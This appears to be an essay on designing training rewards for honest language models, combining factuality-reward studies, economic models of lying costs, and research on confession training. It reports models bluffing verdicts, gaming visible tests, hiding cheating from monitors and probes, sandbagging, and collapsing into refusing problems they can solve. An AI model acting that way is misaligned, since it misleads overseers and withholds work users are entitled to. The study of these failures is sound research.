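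The Baichuan team merges claims that repeat each other and weights each remaining claim by its similarity to the sentence it matches best in the answer. That should reduce padding by repetition, but a trivial fact stated in its own sentence could still get a large weight. The team also increases the penalty as the answer's medical quality rises. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, almost none of the penalty applies at 0.75, half at 0.85 and nearly all at 0.95. This keeps a weak model from learning to say little before it can give useful answers.

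Another remedy is to penalize omissions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sample eight answers to each question from the untrained model, keep the claims that Wikipedia supports, and turn the important ones into a checklist. If a trained model's answer agrees with 12 of 20 items, contradicts 2 and omits 6, its recall reward is 12/20 and its precision reward is 12/14. A separate model scores the truth of all the answer's claims, including those outside the checklist. Milgrom's argument for full disclosure required a buyer who could detect concealment. The checklist makes concealment roughly detectable, because it estimates what the model could have said. Li and colleagues report that rewards for precision alone consistently lowered recall.

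*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of these methods so far, and its results are less encouraging. The researchers tried to reproduce five methods, including the continuous reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, but could not reproduce any of them in full. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method, none clearly beat the original model. The only significant gains were a small one for the continuous reward, after they filtered out irrelevant claims, and one that came from extremely short answers.

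The short answers came from a method called FAITH, whose reward suits questions with a one-word answer. When asked for biographies, the FAITH model made 0.6 claims on average, compared with 27.6 before training. Its precision was the highest, at 0.374 against 0.351, but it supplied only 2 percent of the expected number of supported claims, compared with 47 percent before. Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model's confidence is above two thirds. All the runs that used the published learning rate or skipped a preparatory stage of supervised training ended in refusals. The rewards also credited format, and one term in KnowRL's reward depends on tags that the model never produced on open-ended prompts.

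Amatya and colleagues show that the continuous reward rises with the number of claims that are true but irrelevant to the prompt. They found such filler in 36 percent of the biographies written by the model trained with this reward. But the figure was between 36 and 46 percent for every method that gave long answers, so it is unclear whether the reward caused the filler. They also trained for only a tenth of the original number of steps, which may be why they saw less improvement than Luo and colleagues did with a similar Llama model.

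In their audit, where two human annotators agreed, 97 percent of the claim checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65 percent of its rejections were. Training on its verdicts would therefore penalize many true claims for which the search had found no evidence, which would discourage a policy from stating obscure facts. The checker also extracts only verifiable claims, so the reward would not discourage opinions or remarks too vague to check.

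### A verdict that no test can confirm

Sometimes whether a claim can be checked depends on which answer it gives. A model that says a computer program has a bug can prove it with one input on which the program fails, but no number of passed tests will prove that a program is correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what training does when both verdicts must be rewarded.

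In the paper's experiments, the verdict "correct" earns a guaranteed reward u, even when the program has a bug. The verdict "buggy" earns r if the model supplies an input that exposes a bug, and nothing otherwise. Let s be the share of attempts to expose a bug that succeed. (The paper writes b for u and p for s.)

Suppose GRPO samples n answers to a buggy program and k of them are bluffs. A bluff earns u and an attempt earns sr on average, so the group's average is (ku + (n − k)sr)/n. Subtracting it from each payoff leaves

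- ((n − k)/n) · (u − sr) for a bluff, and
- (k/n) · (sr − u) for an attempt.

These always have opposite signs, so any group that contains both kinds of answer pushes the policy towards honest attempts if sr/u is greater than 1, and towards bluffing if it is less than 1. Honesty should therefore survive when sr/u is greater than 1. With u = 0.6 and s = 0.77, for example, that requires r to be more than about 0.78.

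This calculation leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation that GRPO normally includes. For one of their models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the division would move the threshold to about r = u. They did not train any models with the division, so their thresholds may not apply to the standard algorithm.

The penalty for wrong answers has the same structure, with "I don't know" as the sure option. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing in GRPO, so we can add c/(1 − c) to each. "I don't know" then earns c/(1 − c), a right answer earns 1/(1 − c), and a wrong answer earns 0. The ratio sr/u becomes s/c, so the model should keep answering through training if its accuracy s is above the confidence threshold c.

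### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models in seven conditions, with values of sr/u above and below 1. They measured s before training. Two conditions used Python functions, half of which contained a bug that the researchers had inserted. Four used logic puzzles written in a language called Datalog. Each puzzle asks whether a goal follows from given facts and rules, which can be proved by a chain of steps if it does or by a list of everything that follows if it doesn't. The researchers gave a reward of u for an unproved "derivable" so that it would have the same role as "correct". The seventh condition used school mathematics problems with a penalty for wrong answers.

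Honesty here means the share of buggy programs that a model calls buggy, the share of underivable goals that it calls underivable, or the share of mathematics problems that it answers. A run "survives" if honesty ends at 60 percent or more and "collapses" if it ends at 20 percent or less. The "sharpened" models had already gone through a round of training that rewarded only valid proofs.

| Condition | Success rate s before training | Nearest ratio sr/u at which every run collapsed | Nearest ratio at which every run survived |
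|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two-step puzzles, sharpened model | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-step logic puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Three-step puzzles, sharpened model | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Python, Qwen coder model | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which is a good result for a formula with no fitted constants. But the evidence is thin in places, because most entries rest on a single run, the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the gap between collapse and survival is wide for Python. In two conditions, models survived at ratios slightly below 1.

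### The early dip

The simple comparison considers only buggy programs. On correct ones, "correct" is the right answer, and training makes it more likely. Since the policy uses the same verdict for both, learning to say "correct" about correct programs also makes it say so more often about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step increases honesty only if

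sr/u > 1 + κ,

where κ measures the pull of the correct programs. Here s gives more weight to programs on which the model is still undecided.

For Python, κ is the product of two numbers. The first compares how uncertain the model's verdicts are on correct programs with how uncertain they are on buggy ones. Each program contributes h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model outputs "buggy". This is 0.25 when h is 0.5 and zero when the model always gives the same verdict. The second number, the coupling, is how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on buggy programs. For the coder model, these were 1.04 and 0.89 before training, so κ was about 0.92. Honesty would therefore rise from the first step only at a ratio of about 1.9, or 2.1 with s measured in the ordinary way.

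As the model's verdicts on correct programs settle during training, κ shrinks towards zero and the threshold falls back to 1. A run whose ratio lies between the two thresholds should therefore become less honest before it becomes more honest. On the two-step puzzles, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99 percent honesty to between 84 and 94 percent, then recovered to at least 94. The dip was much deeper on Python. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder model called 66 percent of buggy programs buggy at the start and none by step 30. It had recovered to only 39 percent when the run ended at step 100. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have wrongly concluded that this ratio leads to bluffing.

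When the researchers trained the coder model only on buggy programs, which makes κ zero, the dip disappeared. But this training didn't teach the model to recognize correct programs, and by step 30 it labeled all of them buggy.

### Recovery below the threshold

When the ratio is just below 1, bluffing earns more reward at first, so attempts become rarer. But the remaining attempts succeed more often, because the checker rewards only valid ones. The race in the paper's title is between these two changes, and honesty recovers if the success rate rises far enough before the attempts disappear.

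On the two-step puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, an attempt needed a success rate of about 0.81 to score as well as a bluff, and the model started at 0.77. In all four runs, honesty fell, to as little as 6 percent in one, and then rose to between 68 and 85 percent. By the end, the success rate had reached about 0.87. Honesty lasted in one of two runs at 0.93 and in none at 0.80.

To test whether improvement was the cause, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. The lottery awarded r for an honest verdict with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not the proof was valid. Expected payoffs were the same at the start, but a better proof earned nothing extra. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with the checker, five survived, two ended in between and two collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, the success rate of attempts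 ended 12 percentage points above the untrained model's, and only about one of those points came from attempting easier puzzles.

The models that collapsed on the two-step puzzles still represented the truth internally. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations. In ten collapsed models, it scored a random derivable puzzle higher than a random underivable one 92 to 99 percent of the time. But the underivable puzzles' scores had all risen, so at its original cutoff the classifier labelled 55 to 98 percent of them derivable, as the models themselves now did. A lie detector with a threshold set before training could miss bluffs like these.

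### Paying too much for the honest verdict

Setting r very high to make attempts more attractive can be harmful, because the two kinds of program are coupled. A strong push towards "buggy" on buggy programs also pushes the model towards "buggy" on correct ones, where that answer is false. From measurements taken before training, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this effect would outweigh the opposing push from the correct programs at a ratio of about 2.2. The table shows the Python results at the end of each run.

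| | Before training | Ratio 0.95 | Ratio 1.25 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder: buggy programs called buggy (percent) | 66 | 0 | 39 | 74 | 93 |
| Qwen coder: correct programs called correct (percent) | 80 | 100 | 97 | 79 | 45 |
| Phi-3.5-mini: buggy programs called buggy (percent) | 65 | 3 | 49 | 66 | 87 |
| Phi-3.5-mini: correct programs called correct (percent) | 74 | 100 | 94 | 78 | 52 |

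At a ratio of 3, both models caught most of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. With correct and buggy programs weighted equally, the coder model's overall accuracy was 73 percent before training, 76.5 percent at a ratio of 2 and 69 percent at a ratio of 3. A measure of honesty based only on buggy programs would have ranked the ratio of 3 highest.

Calling a correct program "buggy" always scored zero, because no input could expose a bug in it, while calling it "correct" scored u. A sender who could tell correct programs from buggy ones and chose the best reply to each would never have made a false accusation.

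### Where learning parts from equilibrium

The honesty conditions of the earlier models describe equilibria, but they do not establish whether a policy that learns from its own samples will reach one. On three-step puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov used the same payoffs, with r/u = 1.39, for two versions of one model. The sharpened version started with a success rate of 0.77, which put its ratio at 1.07, and three runs ended with 78 to 82 percent honesty. The other version started at 0.66, with a ratio of 0.92, and three runs fell to between 4 and 15 percent honesty.

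By the end of those three runs, the success rate had risen to between 0.76 and 0.78, about where the sharpened model started, and honest attempts now earned more reward than bluffs. Yet the policies were only 20 to 47 percent honest after 160 steps, because they had nearly stopped making attempts and had few samples to recover from. A sender who calculates payoffs would have switched to honesty at once. If the attempts had disappeared, no group would have contained both kinds of answer, and training could not have moved the policy toward honesty, however much reward honesty would have earned by then. Whether rewards lead to honesty therefore depends on the model's ability at the start of training as well as at the end.

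In equilibrium models, a sender can also respond to each situation separately. In Kartik's model, other sellers' behavior affects a seller of poor goods only through the buyer's beliefs. In training, however, an update on one question changes the answers to others, which caused the early dip and the false accusations.

The runs on school mathematics show the same effect with the confidence-threshold penalty. The model began with an accuracy of 70 percent. With a penalty of about 2.9 points (a threshold of 0.75), its accuracy passed 75 percent within 40 steps, and it went on answering 94 percent of the problems. In the two runs with a penalty of 9.4 points (a threshold of 0.90), its accuracy reached only 77 to 80 percent before it nearly stopped answering. Both of these runs ended with the model saying "I don't know" to at least 99 percent of problems, including every one that it had solved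 in all eight attempts before training. A sender who applied the 0.90 threshold to each problem separately would have kept answering those.

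## How should a penalty be set if honesty is the aim?

A developer can't simply choose the largest penalty, because in the school mathematics runs the harsher penalty produced a model that said "I don't know" to problems it could solve. Most of the schemes so far penalize senders for making false statements. A developer might prefer to penalize them for causing false beliefs, since a true statement can deceive people and a lie doesn't always do so.

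### False statements or false beliefs

In *Truth and Deception*, Jeremy Bertomeu and Edwige Cheynel attach a separate cost to each. In the simplest case, a sender knows the true state s exactly and sends a report r. Language is imperfect, so the literally correct report is s + x, where x is a discrepancy that the sender knows and the receiver doesn't. On a résumé, s might be an applicant's ability, and s + x might be the grades and job titles meant to reflect it. An able applicant who accurately lists poor grades will give an employer the wrong impression.

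Let P be the receiver's estimate of the state after reading the report. The sender wants this estimate to be as high as possible, and the sender's payoff is

P − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P − s)².

The first cost grows with the distance between the report and the literal truth, and its weight, c, corresponds to Kartik's k. The second cost grows with the error in the receiver's belief, and its weight is e.

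Bertomeu and Cheynel look for an equilibrium in which both sides follow straight-line rules. Suppose the receiver's estimate rises by β for each unit added to the report. At the sender's best report, the gain from adding a little more equals the increase in the two costs:

β = c(r − s − x) + eβ(P − s).

The receiver's estimates are right on average, so the last term averages to zero. Average exaggeration is therefore β/c, a ratio of gain to cost like Kartik's b/k.

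To find β, solve this condition for r. The sender's report puts a weight of (c + eβ)/(c + eβ²) on the state and c/(c + eβ²) on the language noise x. A receiver who knows these weights can work out how strongly to respond to the report, and in equilibrium that response must equal β. When the state and the noise each have a variance of 1, this requires

eβ² + (2c − e)β − c = 0.

With c = 1 and e = 0, the solution is β = 0.5. Raising e to 4 increases β to 0.81. Since c is 1, average exaggeration also rises from 0.5 to 0.81.

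A penalty on false beliefs makes the sender exaggerate more. To avoid misleading the receiver, the sender filters out most of the language noise, whose weight in the report falls from 1 to 0.28. The receiver then trusts the report more, which makes each unit of exaggeration more valuable to the sender. The receiver expects the extra exaggeration and subtracts it. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows the results for other values of c and e.

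| Cost of false statements c | Cost of false beliefs e | Average exaggeration | Receiver's average squared error | Sender's average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.500 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.053 | 0.709 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.276 | 0.812 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 9.76 | 0.001 | 4.808 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 | below 0.001 | 0.985 |

When e is zero, the sender passes on all the language noise, however large c, the penalty on false statements, is. Raising c then reduces exaggeration but gives the receiver no more information. When e is 4, raising c from 1 to 4 increases the receiver's error fivefold, because it pushes the sender back towards literal wording.

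There are two ways to get close to full revelation. With a very small c, the sender ignores the noise but exaggerates enormously and pays heavily for it. (If c is exactly zero, nothing ties words to facts, and a straight-line equilibrium conveys nothing.) The other way is to make e very large. The sender's average penalty then approaches

1/(2c) + c/2.

The first term is the penalty for predictable exaggeration. The second is the penalty for leaving out the language noise, which counts as lying because it departs from the literal truth. The sum reaches its minimum of 1 at c = 1. Raising c to 4 would more than double it without giving the receiver any more information. Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore find that the most efficient policies combine a heavy penalty for false beliefs with some tolerance for false statements, since a strict penalty on falsehoods also punishes the corrections that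 make a report informative.

Whether to have a lying cost depends on how noisy the language is. If c is zero, senders can still report intervals, as in cheap talk, and a large e makes those intervals very fine. The sender's average penalty then approaches 0.89 in this example, slightly less than the 1 above. If the noise had a standard deviation below 0.89 instead of 1, the sender would do better with a positive lying cost.

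The sender's penalty can be much lower if it depends on the combination of the two errors. Bertomeu and Cheynel add a term that multiplies the departure from literal truth by the error in belief. With c = 1 and e = 100, for example, a suitable weight on this term turns the total penalty into half the square of

(r − s − x) + 10(P − s).

Under this formula, a departure from literal wording incurs no penalty if the receiver's belief is off by one tenth as much in the opposite direction. The sender's average penalty falls from 0.985 to 0.004 and average exaggeration from 0.99 to 0.09, while the receiver's error stays below 0.01. An authority would need to know the size and direction of both errors to apply the formula exactly, and the paper presents it as a stylized way to reduce penalties for lies that mislead nobody. American securities law separates the two errors more crudely. The regulator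 can penalize a material misstatement without evidence that any investor relied on it, but courts typically award damages only for losses that the misstatement caused.

A developer who wanted to penalize readers' false beliefs in training would have to measure those beliefs, for example by asking a person or another model for an estimate after they read the policy's answer. In the paper, the standard of comparison is what the sender believes, so the developer would need to know what the policy "knows" as well as the correct answer.

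The reader also has to keep learning as the policy changes. If the reader is fixed and takes every report literally, the sender's best average exaggeration is 1/(c + e). With c = 1, raising e from 0 to 4 would cut it from 1 to 0.2, the opposite of what happens with an alert reader. Penalties set for a fixed reader could therefore suit a product whose users take answers at face value.

The main advantage of penalizing false beliefs in the reader is that the penalty also covers omissions and misleading selections of true facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that training against a lie detector can push a policy towards answers that mislead in these ways. The main objection is that a policy trained on the reader's estimate could learn what makes a particular reader model give the right number, even if the same answer would confuse a person.

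### Removing exaggeration or discounting it

A developer who penalizes false statements still has to decide whether to eliminate exaggeration or allow some and rely on the listener to discount it. Economists have studied a similar choice in contracts, where one party commits in advance to how it will respond to another's report.

Suppose an insurer pays a fraction α of every dollar claimed, and padding a claim by z takes effort that the claimant would pay kz² to avoid. Padding brings in αz, so the claimant pads by α/(2k). Only α = 0 stops padding completely, but the policy then pays the same amount whatever the loss, which defeats its purpose. Let k be 1, and suppose the risk the claimant still bears is equivalent to a loss of (1 − α)². The insurer can recover predictable padding through the premium, so the total cost of the arrangement is this risk plus the effort spent on padding.

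| Share of each claimed dollar paid (α) | Padding | Cost of padding | Cost of remaining risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The best contract pays 80 cents per dollar and allows padding of 0.4. A contract that kept everyone honest would cost five times as much. *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Crocker and Morgan, 1998) applies this kind of reasoning to insurance fraud.

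The earlier *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies contracts between a risk-averse person, who has a random endowment and can falsify it at a cost, and a risk-neutral partner. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that prevents all falsification has terms that stay constant over the lowest endowments and then rise less than one for one with the endowment. These terms reduce the gain from falsifying but also limit risk sharing. Lacker and Weinberg find that the best contract overall may therefore involve some falsification, though not at the highest endowments, and they identify conditions under which complete honesty is best.

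The shape of the lying cost matters here for the same reason as in the honesty conditions for sellers. If every dollar of padding cost the claimant 70 cents, starting with the first, the insurer could pay up to 70 cents per claimed dollar without encouraging any padding. With the squared cost, the first few cents of padding cost the claimant almost nothing. *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021) cites a model by Crocker and Slemrod in which preventing all manipulation is prohibitively expensive when small lies are cheap. In the paper's own model, the best contract sometimes involves manipulation even when manipulating is costly.

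Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, consider claims that an insurer cannot usefully audit. The insurer's best response is to underpay systematically at the margin, although the prospect of lawsuits limits the underpayment. Hays (2002), in *Study: Auto Insurers Underpay On Claims*, reported that Crocker and a colleague had found this pattern in car accident data and concluded that insurers routinely underpaid claims for soft-tissue injuries and lost wages to deter fraud. An insurers' organization denied that companies did so deliberately.

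The main objection to discounting is that it hurts anyone who reports honestly. An accident victim who does not pad a claim receives too little. Likewise, users who expect exaggeration from an AI system that reports accurately will end up with estimates that are too low.

For yes-or-no decisions, a stricter standard can take the place of a discount. Suppose an applicant should pass a test if their quality is at least 0.5, approval is worth 0.2 to them, and the cost of falsifying their quality equals the amount they change it by. With a pass mark of 0.5, everyone above 0.3 passes, some by cheating. With a pass mark of 0.7, everyone above 0.5 passes and nobody below 0.5 gains by cheating. Every decision is then correct, but qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 have to falsify their results to pass. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) finds that the best tests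 for the decision-maker rely on such "productive falsification". These tests also give unqualified applicants some chance of approval, so that they have less to gain by cheating.

### When people differ in how much they exaggerate

If every sender exaggerates by the same amount, a listener can subtract it and lose nothing. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study what to do when the amount varies. A search engine, for example, wants to rank websites by their true relevance η but sees only data x, which site owners can manipulate. An owner with gaming ability γ can raise x above η at a cost of (x − η)²/(2γ), a squared lying cost that differs from one owner to another. (The paper's formula also includes a constant for how manipulable the data are, set here to 1.)

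If the search engine's ranking rises by β for each unit of x, an owner's best manipulation is βγ, so the data x equal η + βγ. The search engine can subtract the average manipulation but not each owner's own amount, so variation in γ acts as noise. This noise grows with β, the weight the search engine gives the data.

Let relevance and gaming ability be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Once owners have responded, the average squared error in the rankings is

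(1 − β)² + β⁴,

if the search engine corrects for average manipulation. The first term is the error from making too little use of the data, and the second is the error from manipulation.

| How the search engine chooses the weight β | Weight | Average squared error after owners respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.000 |
| Uses the best weight for unmanipulated data | 1 | 1.000 |
| Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.318 |
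| Commits to the weight with the lowest error | 0.59 | 0.289 |

A weight of 0.68 is the best response to the data it produces, so a search engine that keeps refitting its formula could settle there. Frankel and Kartik prove that a somewhat lower weight is always better. Because 0.68 already makes the best use of the current data, lowering it slightly does almost no harm, but it reduces manipulation, which makes the data more informative.

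Sticking to the lower weight is difficult. At 0.59, owners manipulate less, and an analyst who examined the resulting data would recommend a weight of 0.74. Switching would cut the error from 0.289 to 0.258 at first, then raise it to 0.370 once owners reacted. In a competitive market, a single firm may be unable to resist the switch. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to other banks, even if all banks would make better lending decisions if they all underused the scores.

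Training a language model can follow the same cycle. Suppose reviewers prefer answers that cite many sources, because careful answers usually do. Training then produces more citations, and the policy can add impressive but useless ones more easily on some topics than on others. A developer who retrains the reward model on each new batch of answers re-estimates the weight on citations each time. Frankel and Kartik's result suggests setting that weight lower than the estimate from the latest batch.

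This approach doesn't require a detector, so the policy has none to evade. However, a developer who tests reward models only on existing answers will prefer the higher weight. The advice can also be wrong if the ability to game the measure is valuable, as in Frankel and Kartik's example of a college that cares about students' skill at studying for tests as well as their aptitude. A lower weight also doesn't help users who take the remaining exaggerations literally.

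### Lowering what a lie earns

A developer can reduce the reward for lying instead of raising its cost, as the listener did above by responding less to each report. In Kartik's model, separating sellers exaggerate by at most b/k, so halving b lowers that limit as much as doubling k does. For other penalties, b matters more. The flat penalty that honesty requires is b², so halving b reduces it by three quarters.

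A smaller reward also discourages lies that no detector would catch. In the earlier example of a perfect disguise that costs 0.03, an ordinary fine can work again once b falls below about 0.17, because the best lie then earns less than 0.03.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) compares ways of correcting an AI agent that cheats on its tasks. Some tasks are impossible to complete honestly, and the agent may not know which. Passing a task earns a reward of 1, whether or not the agent cheated. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05, hiding it lowers the payoff by another 0.05, and a monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating but only 30 percent of hidden cheating. If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor catches cheating, the average payoff is 0.05 for open cheating and 0.6 for hidden cheating.

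When the agent knows a task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so training favours hidden cheating unless the monitor catches more than 90 percent of it. If honest work on a solvable task is worth 0.8 after subtracting the effort it takes, the agent works honestly only when it thinks the task has less than a 25 percent chance of being impossible.

The developer can instead remove the reward for cheating, for example by repairing a faulty test that lets cheats pass. Hidden cheating then earns −0.1, whether or not the monitor detects it, so it is never the best choice. However, developers can repair only the flaws they know about. If they find those flaws through a monitor, any cheating the monitor misses still earns its reward.

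A developer can also pay the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. In this example, the payment must exceed the 0.6 that hidden cheating earns. If it is 0.7 and the developer checks no reports, the agent gives up on every task with more than a 12.5 percent chance of being impossible, including many that it could solve. If the developer checks about 19 percent of reports and pays nothing for false ones, the agent works honestly on tasks with up to a 25 percent chance of being impossible and reports the rest. But if the developer checks half of all reports, the agent goes back to hidden cheating on tasks with a 25 to 71 percent chance of being impossible, because the expected payment for reporting them falls below 0.6.

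The right share to check depends on how much hidden cheating the monitor misses, which the developer cannot learn from that monitor. The timing of the reward for reporting can also matter. Hochberg simulated a single neural network that handled all the tasks, and introduced the reward and the penalty together. With a simple learning rule, reporting had not replaced hidden cheating by the end of training in about half of the runs. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, reporting did not replace hidden cheating in any run. Rewarding reports from the start of training solved the problem in nearly all runs.

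No one has directly tested the model's assumptions on language models, and the evidence that Hochberg reanalyses is more favourable to penalties than the model is. That evidence comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which trained language models to write code, rewarded them for passing a visible test, and penalised them for apparent deception, as measured by a probe of their internal activations. Hochberg looked for runs in which the pass rate on the visible test exceeded the pass rate on all tests, including hidden ones, by more than 30 percentage points.

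| Size of the probe penalty | Runs | Share with a gap above 30 points (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 72 |
| 1 | 86 | 53 |
| 3 | 90 | 34 |
| 10 | 90 | 14 |

Higher penalties went with fewer large gaps, but the probe was a poor guide to which runs had succeeded. In 67 of the penalized runs, it gave answers low deception scores on both the trained model's activations and the original model's, yet in 33 of these runs the gap was still more than 10 points. A developer who raises a penalty should therefore judge the result by behavioural tests that were not used in training. According to Hochberg, OpenAI does not change the reward of a training sample when its misalignment monitors flag it, because penalizing flagged samples might teach models to hide misalignment.

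### Rewarding a separate confession

Hochberg's scheme makes an agent choose between cheating and reporting, whereas the method in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) lets a model collect the rewards for both. The model first answers the user, and the usual reward model scores the answer for qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness. A further message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

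In the seller's game, a confession would be a second report with a bias of zero, because the seller already has the order and the second report can't change it. A model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues, who worked on the method, compare this to an anonymous tip line where people can turn themselves in and keep what they gained (*Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, 2026).

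The reward model for confessions can still make mistakes, so honesty has to be the easier way to satisfy it. Barak and colleagues give the example of a programming task on which an honest solution has a 10 percent chance of passing and a trick has a 50 percent chance, so the trick is the better choice for the answer. Suppose the reward model for confessions would also accept a false denial half the time. A model that cheated can instead point to the exact line of code that games the test, which is easy to check. If the reward model accepts such admissions more than half the time, confessing earns more than denying.

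OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke its instructions in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22 percent of those. According to OpenAI, most failures to confess came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed.

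A more demanding experiment used the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required word count after each sentence, whatever the sentence's true length. During training, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rules, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This supports the argument that honesty can be easier to reward in a confession than in an answer. But counting words is an especially favourable case, because a judge can easily confirm an admission once the model points out the sentence.

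Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure. On a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, confessions appeared to get worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

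Developers can use the method in all kinds of training without answer keys, because the judge can reward a confession that presents convincing evidence. But honesty loses its advantage when an admission is no easier to verify than a denial. If an answer contains a subtle flaw that the judge cannot find, the judge may accept "I followed every instruction", or a confession to some trivial fault. A more capable model might also be better at predicting which denials the judge would believe. The case for confession training is therefore strongest for blatant misbehaviour, where evidence is easy to produce.

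Confessions also cover only what the request asks about, so a model may answer honestly without revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge. When they gave monitors confessions instead of the model's written reasoning, the monitors in many cases became worse at detecting the behaviour in question. However, several of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, not whether the model had done something wrong.

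The two rewards are separate, but both train the same model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training could in principle make ordinary answers worse, because it changes the weights that produce them. The paper's method instead stores the honest reporter in an add-on to the network, which developers switch off while the model writes its main answer. Shared weights could also be useful, since the confessing model has access to the internal activations behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down.

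The main objection to confessions is that they leave the original reward for cheating in place. OpenAI says the method reveals bad behaviour but does not prevent it. Subtracting a penalty from the answer's reward after each confession would restore the bias that the design removes, because admitting a fault would again reduce the model's reward. A developer can instead use confessions to find faulty tests and repair them before later training. The model keeps its reward for the answer it confessed to, but the same trick earns nothing on the repaired test.
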